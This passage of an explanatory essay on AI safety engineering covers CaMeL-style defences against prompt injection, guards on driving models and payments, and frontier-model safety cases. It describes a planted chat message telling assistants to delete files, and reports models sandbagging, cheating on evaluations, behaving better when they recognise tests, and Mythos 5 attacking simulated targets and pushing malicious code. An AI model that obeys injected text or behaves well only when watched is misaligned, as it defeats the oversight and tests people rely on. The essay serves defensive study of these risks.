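The share of failures that have a common cause is hard to know. By the 3/p rule, showing that two layers fail together less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests of the pair without a joint failure. A single component would need the same number of tests to show the same failure rate, so using two layers does not make the claim easier to test. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence at high reliability, and no strong reason to believe in it, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco,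 for example, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person along the road. Two separately developed perception systems could both fail in such a case if neither developer had thought to include it in training or tests.

Different layers are worth having even without proof that they are independent. A nuclear plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, which engineers assure to the highest standard. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. If it worked less well than expected, the plant would shut down more often, but the safety claim would still hold.

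### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to agents that read untrusted text in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, limits what a prompt injection in that text can make the agent do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one language model plan the work and another read the untrusted text.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how the parts work together. A user wants to send Bob the message "Meeting at 3pm", and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

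1. A planning model receives the user's request, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the messages and returns an email address.
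4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it. The address counts as untrusted because it came from the channel. The text "Meeting at 3pm" counts as trusted because the user supplied it.
5. Before the program sends anything, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

Suppose a stranger has posted a message in the channel, telling AI assistants to delete the user's files. The message never reaches the planning model. The reading model does receive it and might follow the instruction, but has no tool for deleting files, and the interpreter treats whatever the reading model returns as an address.

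The stranger could still trick the reading model into returning the wrong address. But if the policy allows sending only to addresses that come from a trusted source, the interpreter will refuse to send the message.

That policy would also block the honest request, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel. A designer could relax the policy by having the software ask the user to confirm the address. The safety of the action would then depend on whether the user noticed a wrong address.

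### What CaMeL guarantees

Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan that follows from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch. The interpreter also enforces the policies on every call, controlling what data may reach each action.

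A filter that stops 99% of attacks becomes less useful as an attacker makes more attempts, but repeated attempts do not weaken CaMeL's guarantee. If someone asks a smart-home assistant to list tomorrow's events, the plan contains no step that opens a window, and no wording in a calendar invitation can add one.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking the labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the current version can miss indirect influence. For example, a variable may keep its trusted label even when an untrusted value determines whether the program changes it. The interpreter is conventional software, so engineers can find the cause of this fault in the code and correct it, which they can't do with a language model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

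Several kinds of harm fall outside the guarantee:

- The reading model can give a wrong answer, with or without an attacker. It might return the address of a different Bob or leave a warning out of a summary.
- A policy can be mistaken. If it lets the agent send private files to anyone in the company, the interpreter will enforce that rule faithfully.
- The user can ask for something harmful. The planning model treats the user's request as trusted, so CaMeL does not stop a customer from asking for a fraudulent refund.

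*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists gaps in the design, including manipulated outputs, trust in the user's first prompt, and side channels. Side channels reveal information indirectly, for instance through how long a program takes to run.

The guarantee also does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Even if each agent follows its own plan correctly, one agent's output can become another's instruction, so untrusted text can be treated as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues developed a version of CaMeL that also keeps instructions and data separate between agents. They tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with the new version.

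One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. By the 3/p rule, this gives 95% confidence that similar attacks succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. The tests therefore show no benefit from CaMeL for this model, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might defeat the model. The argument for CaMeL is based on its design, so it does not depend on whether the testers were as skilled as future attackers.

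### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

The guarantee reduces the number of tasks completed, because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. The table shows the share of 112 tasks that each model completed. They turned on no policies, so the losses come from the fixed plans and the separation of data from instructions.

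| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | New multi-agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Each figure is uncertain by about six to nine percentage points, so GPT-5.5's five-point loss with CaMeL in each agent could be partly chance. Peters-Gill and colleagues find that stronger models generally lose less, although Fable 5 lost 21 points here. On a different benchmark, Fable 5 lost seven points, excluding the many tasks it refused, while GPT-5.5 lost 13.

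Many tasks failed because the agent learned only partway through that it needed another step. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program had no step to check for this, so it continued with the wrong data, which could be worse for a maintenance engineer than an error message.

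Policies can also block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 22 others, the plan ran but did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model might reduce these failures. The policies blocked at least 17 more tasks.

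*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a lower completion rate for an adapted version of CaMeL, at 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, completed 59. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but a few succeeded against SecureClaw. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or add instructions to the prompt.

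Preventing an agent from improvising can also make it safer. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a credential it had searched for. If it had been following a fixed plan without that search, the task would have failed, which would have been much better for the company than losing its database. A fixed plan could still include a dangerous command, so the company would also need a policy on deletions.

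CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, but some hazards depend on the order of actions. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, then uses a conventional verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. One rule requires an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Another requires an agent that opens an incident ticket to eventually resolve the incident or pass it on.

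CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs in a test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds to CaMeL but not how often the addition would be useful. Such rules can help hazard analysts because STPA covers missing and badly timed commands as well as wrong ones. For Replit's agent, an engineer could require a backup before any change to a live table, and CaMeLoT could reject a program that did not make the backup first.

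Controlling an agent is harder when it operates a computer by looking at the screen. A policy can check the recipient and message when an agent uses an email tool, but a mouse click has only a position. Clicking the same position might log in or delete data, depending on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for the screens that might appear. The average program grew to 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo.

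With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system completed 28% of the 109 tasks in its comparison set with one attempt each, and 57% when the researchers counted a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. An attacker could not add new actions but could mislead the model that read the screen, and so influence which planned actions ran. Foerster and colleagues tried having a second model check the first one's reading, but a misleading image could defeat that check too. The two different models failed from a common cause, which is the problem described in the arithmetic for two layers.

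### A guard on a car's planned path

A guard for a driving model can use physics to determine when to brake. Suppose the model plans a path at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and a radar detects an object on that path. If the guard takes a tenth of a second to react and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 27.8 × 0.1 + 27.8² / (2 × 8) metres to stop, or about 51 metres, so the guard must brake before the object is closer than that. This calculation does not depend on why the model chose the path, or on whether the object is a person or a fallen tree.

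A separate safety system can benefit from having a simpler task. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate safety system could treat everything it detects as an obstacle and put a generous margin around it. They add that even this simpler form of perception is hard to assure if it depends on machine learning.

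Some published safety rules for automated cars, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, check planned actions but rely on what the main system detects. They can flag a bad plan, but they can't account for a pedestrian whom the main system failed to detect. A conventional radar and emergency brake would detect obstacles independently, which makes them closer to the nuclear plant's shutdown system.

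An emergency braking guard covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that divided accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, but emergency braking deals mainly with collisions ahead. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at junctions. Braking can also create a hazard, for instance if the main system correctly identifies a cardboard box but the guard brakes hard for it in front of traffic. Even a robotaxi that stops safely may block a fire engine.

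A path guard would have limited value for Talk2Drive. It could stop a lane change into another vehicle, but it could not detect that the driver had asked for something else.

### Outputs that a guard can check

A planned path is easy to check because its positions and times have a fixed meaning, so engineers can write a rule about them. The guard can measure the distance to an obstacle itself, and it can usually respond safely by braking. Similarly, a company's software can compare a payment's recipient with a list of approved suppliers and its amount with a limit, then hold the payment if either check fails. The delay usually does little harm.

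Even then, the guard enforces only the rule that someone wrote. Without access to delivery records, it would approve a €400 payment to a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. Adding those records would make the guard more useful, but the company would then need to show that the records were reliable.

Some longer outputs are also easier to check than to produce. Bloomfield and Rushby give the examples of schedules, program code and engineering designs, which conventional tools can analyse or simulate. If a reliable program confirms that no train is in two places at once, it does not matter how a model produced the schedule. But a checking tool may not be able to handle a very original design. A simulator that assumes aeroplanes are symmetrical, for example, might not work for one whose left and right sides differ.

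Open-ended advice has none of these advantages. Suppose someone tells the gas company's assistant that they smell gas, have a baby asleep upstairs and can't get the front door open. The right answer depends on the building, the leak and what the person can do. A guard would have to understand the message and know facts that may not be in it. It would probably need its own language model, which might make the same mistake as the one it was checking, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

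Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with a request to rewrite a passage. The user might be improving their English or disguising plagiarism, and the text alone may not show which. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, because a person who needs medical advice, for example, usually can't judge an explanation of it.

The table compares what a guard could check in four kinds of output and what could still go wrong.

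| Output | What the guard can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | Whether the car can stop before an obstacle | The sensors miss the obstacle |
| Payment | The recipient and the amount | The company pays for goods it never received |
| Torque setting | Whether the figure matches the manual | The mechanic is repairing the wrong part |
| Open advice | Banned words and some dangerous topics | The advice is wrong for this person |

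The loss of generality depends on how much of the output the guard has to control. The gas company's assistant could still accept reports in any language and any wording, which is where a general-purpose model is most useful. If the model could choose only from five fixed safety messages, it could not tailor its advice to the caller. Letting the model add its own explanation would restore some of that ability, but the explanation could contradict the fixed message. The company could check that the right message was present, but it could not reliably check the explanation.

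## Safety cases for models with no fixed use

The gas company can design checks for its assistant because it knows what the assistant is for, but the provider of the underlying model has to decide whether to release the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Leading developers therefore look for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some have started to present their conclusions as safety cases.

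### Capability thresholds in place of hazards

A conventional safety case specifies an operating environment, such as a motorway in clear weather. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that the developer of a general-purpose model should instead state who can access the model, how, and with which safeguards. In their example, anyone with a free account can use the model through an API for any purpose.

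Nobody can list all the hazards of releasing a model with no fixed use, so the developer picks a few kinds of catastrophe, works out which abilities a model would need to contribute to each, and sets thresholds for those abilities. It then tests whether the model is below the thresholds. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, along with the precautions they will take if a model reaches one.

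A company's framework applies to all its frontier models, while a safety case covers one model. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to justify the framework too, by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release, because otherwise the safety case shows only that the company followed its own rules.

Their sketch requires the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below one in ten million per year, which no practical amount of testing could demonstrate. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, aim only to show that there is no "unacceptable" risk. They argue that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so a number would suggest more rigour than exists. This is honest, but it gives an assessor no figure to check, whereas SMIRK's assessors could see that 94.4% exceeded the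 required 93%.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for one area of risk, cyberattacks. It is an inability argument, which means the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports it in six steps:

1. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. It can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for those it relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and a way to take the model offline quickly.
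2. For conventional attacks, it writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
3. It chooses proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
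4. It sets a pass mark based on how well people with different levels of skill do without the model. The help counts as dangerous if it lifts a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. It runs the tests, with the model working alone, under human supervision or alongside human participants.
6. It argues that the tests drew out the model's full ability.

The developer starts with a claim that nobody can test directly and ends with a score. Each step in between relies on an assumption, and Goemans and colleagues list the main doubts, called defeaters, next to the claims they threaten. For example, commercial pressure might lead a developer to choose exercises that its model fails, or to keep a dangerous product on the market.

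They also recommend testing the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This is reasonable for human skills that build on each other, but a model's abilities may be more uneven. A model that is of little use to a beginner might still save an expert weeks on one difficult step.

### From failing a test to being unable

If the model fails all 40 exercises, then by the 3/p rule the developer can be 95% confident only that it would succeed in fewer than about 7% of attempts at similar exercises. Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

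A model's failure on a test also proves little about what it could do with better instructions, tools or further training. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to keep improving these until further effort barely improves the model's performance, at least when the attacker in the risk model is sophisticated. Even then, a government might be able to train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the testers lack.

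They recommend setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for such surprises. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the margin covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools. Once actual improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024. Their main protection against it is to train the model on correct solutions, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability. The training can still fail to reveal the ability if the examples don't suit the model.

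Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have solved a difficult task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Overestimating a model's abilities might lead a developer to restrict it unnecessarily, but for an inability argument, missing an ability is the more dangerous error.

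### What replaced inability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. It applied the stronger safeguards meant for models above that threshold, including classifiers that block dangerous conversations about such weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model.

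This decision followed the normal rule for a safety case, that a system counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. The inability argument had failed, so the company acted without waiting for proof of danger.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. That September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a capability level it calls CB-1.

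For these risks, the company now argues that its safeguards stop people from using the abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. An inability argument could not justify treating them differently, because both have the same abilities. The case for Fable therefore depends on how well its safeguards withstand attackers, and premise 5 (an environment that is not hostile) fails again.

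Inability arguments remain in use at higher thresholds. Anthropic's next level, CB-2, covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not reach this level. Later in September, it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, which still had several of the weaknesses that had supported the judgment about Mythos 5.1.

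*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence for Mythos 5.2. In a trial, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were.

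Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but wants to know what score would have put it above. In the template, the developer sets the pass mark from human performance, so the test has a criterion for failure. Without such a criterion, a developer has to decide what the results mean after seeing them.

Another threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly three times. Anthropic and METR may not be measuring quite the same thing. But if the limit is two, METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule out that Anthropic has passed it, and ruling that out was the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

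A model's own misaligned behaviour can cause harm without anyone misusing the model, so this risk needs a different argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about it. One is an inability claim, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

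The August report and the September assessment of Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic said that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Engineers expect a safety case to work this way, with experience of the system able to weaken the argument as well as support it.

### Tests that the model recognises

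*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AISI on 2 December 2026, is based on tests of models before release. In one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Premise 7 requires test evidence to represent behaviour in service. Volkswagen broke this premise deliberately when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A language model can recognise tests without being programmed to, because it can detect that a situation looks artificial.

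If the test inputs had the same distribution as the inputs in service, a model could not tell them apart. A model that reliably tells them apart has detected a difference that the testers missed or could not remove. Suppose a company runs 30,000 tests without a failure, but the model identifies 96% of them as tests. If its behaviour in those tests is no evidence of its behaviour in service, only the other 1,200 count. By the 3/p rule, they support a failure probability below 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000.

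The 96% figure does not by itself justify such a large discount. It comes from an alignment evaluation, and a model might be less suspicious of a plain message about a smell of gas. The model might also suspect a test just as often in real use, so its suspicion would not make the tests unrepresentative. And a model that suspects a test may still behave the same way, as Anthropic asks of Claude. Testers therefore need to measure how much behaviour changes, which cheema criticised Anthropic for not doing.

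peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a small experiment on this question. The researcher gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

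Someone who saw only the labelled runs would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of almost five. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier research, and calls the results very tentative. The runs without the line were also artificial, so 34% is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in real use. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor in both conditions, so some of the improvement does not depend on announcing the test.

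Models also make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulations to recreate the British test in which Mythos 5's actions had affected real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

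Newer models behaved better in this scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The two explanations lead to different predictions about behavior in deployment, because only the effect of training would carry over to situations the model takes to be real.

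Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety when the model may be able to recognise the test and behave well in it. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model has serious hidden misalignment, and the tests would miss it 20% of the time but never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the assessor's estimate falls to about 2%. If the model can recognise the tests and behave well in them, so that they would miss the misalignment 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

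Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This partly restores premise 7, but testers would have to check it again for each new model.

They can also look inside the model for signals that appear when it recognizes a test. If they find such signals, they can suppress them and see whether the model behaves differently. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access. Without it, governments may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about loss of control.

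### Confidence in a chain of claims

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how doubts compound in a fragment of the cyber inability template. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must be true for its conclusion to hold. If the parts are independent and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the assessor can be only about 70% (0.95^7) sure of the whole. To be 95% sure of the whole, the assessor would need to be 99.3% sure of each part.

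The other method adds up the doubts. If the total doubt allowed is 5%, each of seven parts can have about 0.7%, which again requires 99.3% confidence in each. In a full safety case with 50 such parts, each could have only 0.1%. It is hard to imagine an expert being 99.9% sure that a capture-the-flag exercise is a good substitute for an attack on a power station.

Barrett and colleagues also used language models in place of experts in the Delphi method, a structured way of combining several people's estimates. They value this approach because it is reproducible. But the models may share mistakes, so a reproducible estimate can still be wrong.

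They suggest that the arithmetic may improve if developers support a claim with several different arguments, so that it can survive the failure of one. Anthropic does this in its Risk Report, which draws on experience with earlier models, work with adversarially designed training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and alignment tests to support the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Some of this evidence supports only "somewhat unlikely" by itself, but the combined evidence can support a stronger conclusion if the different types don't share a weakness. For example, if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, both the current tests and the favourable record of earlier models could be misleading.

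### What safety engineers object to

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice that makes it useful. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduce risks throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence for that safety. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly finish a model and then argue that they have found no unacceptable risks in it.

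Their criticism extends to the template's notation. The claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence about monitoring, with no argument to connect them. This is a flaw in the reasoning as well as the notation, because good monitoring could show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond in time, but not that the model poses no risk of one.

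Feakins and colleagues also object to counting only catastrophes as hazards. One influential proposal sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a fault in a model's goals is a hazard only if it could do that much harm. Under such a threshold, a developer could leave out of its safety case the sycophantic GPT-4o update and advice that kills a family in a house with a gas leak.

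Their example covers two hazardous events: a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, and a model hiding its real aims from its developers. For each, they look for controls during development, at deployment and after release. A developer might limit dangerous material in the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards. The developer would then record the remaining risk, and a named person or organisation would decide whether to accept it.

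Moonshot's removal of security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training shows that developers can measure the effect of at least one such control, although the effect was far too small to make the model safe. The top goal in Feakins and colleagues' example is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which also doesn't specify a use. Their approach would better record how a developer reduced risk, but it would not supply the missing context of use.

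Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases mainly as a way to find mistakes. A developer that has to write out its whole argument may discover a gap, and an outsider can challenge a particular step. When Feakins and colleagues criticized the claim about novel attacks, for example, they could identify the faulty step by its label. Safety cases also let developers change their methods as models change.

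Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have long warned that safety cases can create false confidence. ISO 26262 specifies how much evidence a developer needs for car electronics, but no established standard does this for frontier models, so the quality of a case depends heavily on its reviewers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that these include outsiders whose task is to find flaws in the argument.

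### Connecting the model to its use

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to combine claims about a model with claims about the system that uses it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The method, from the University of York, has four kinds of argument, which the gas company could use as follows:

- The ethical argument would cover who benefits from the assistant and who bears the risk, such as callers who don't speak the local language well.
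- The system argument would cover the hazards of a leak and the controls around the model, including human staff.
- The purpose-specific argument would follow AMLAS and show that the model, as adapted for this job, meets the safety requirements.
- The general-purpose argument would cover dangerous capabilities, and show for each that the model lacks it or that safeguards control it.

One of the York group's medical examples shows how these levels should connect. A model that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggested a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made such changes in 3%. The researchers traced this hazard to the model's training. They added a penalty for sudden changes and gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and the rate fell to 8%. The gas company cannot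 retrain a closed model this way, so it depends on what the provider can show.

Much of what providers now publish would not help a company using a model to answer calls about gas leaks. A careful argument that the model cannot design a new biological weapon is almost no evidence of whether it will tell a caller to open the windows and leave the house. Habli and colleagues recognise this difference. They want developers to show with high confidence that models do not hide behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, and to assess the risk of harm once someone has chosen a use.

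The gas company's 30,000 test messages are useful only if the model gives the same advice to real callers, so the company needs evidence of whether the model behaves differently when tested. The provider could switch the model's internal signs of test awareness on and off, compare its answers, and publish the difference for each version. The company could then judge how far to trust its own tests, which it could not do from a general statement that the risk of catastrophe is low.

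Habli and colleagues give no worked example of a general-purpose model's capability claims supporting the safety case of a finished product. They say case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed, and describe safety arguments for frontier models as an early field of research that has not yet received independent scrutiny.
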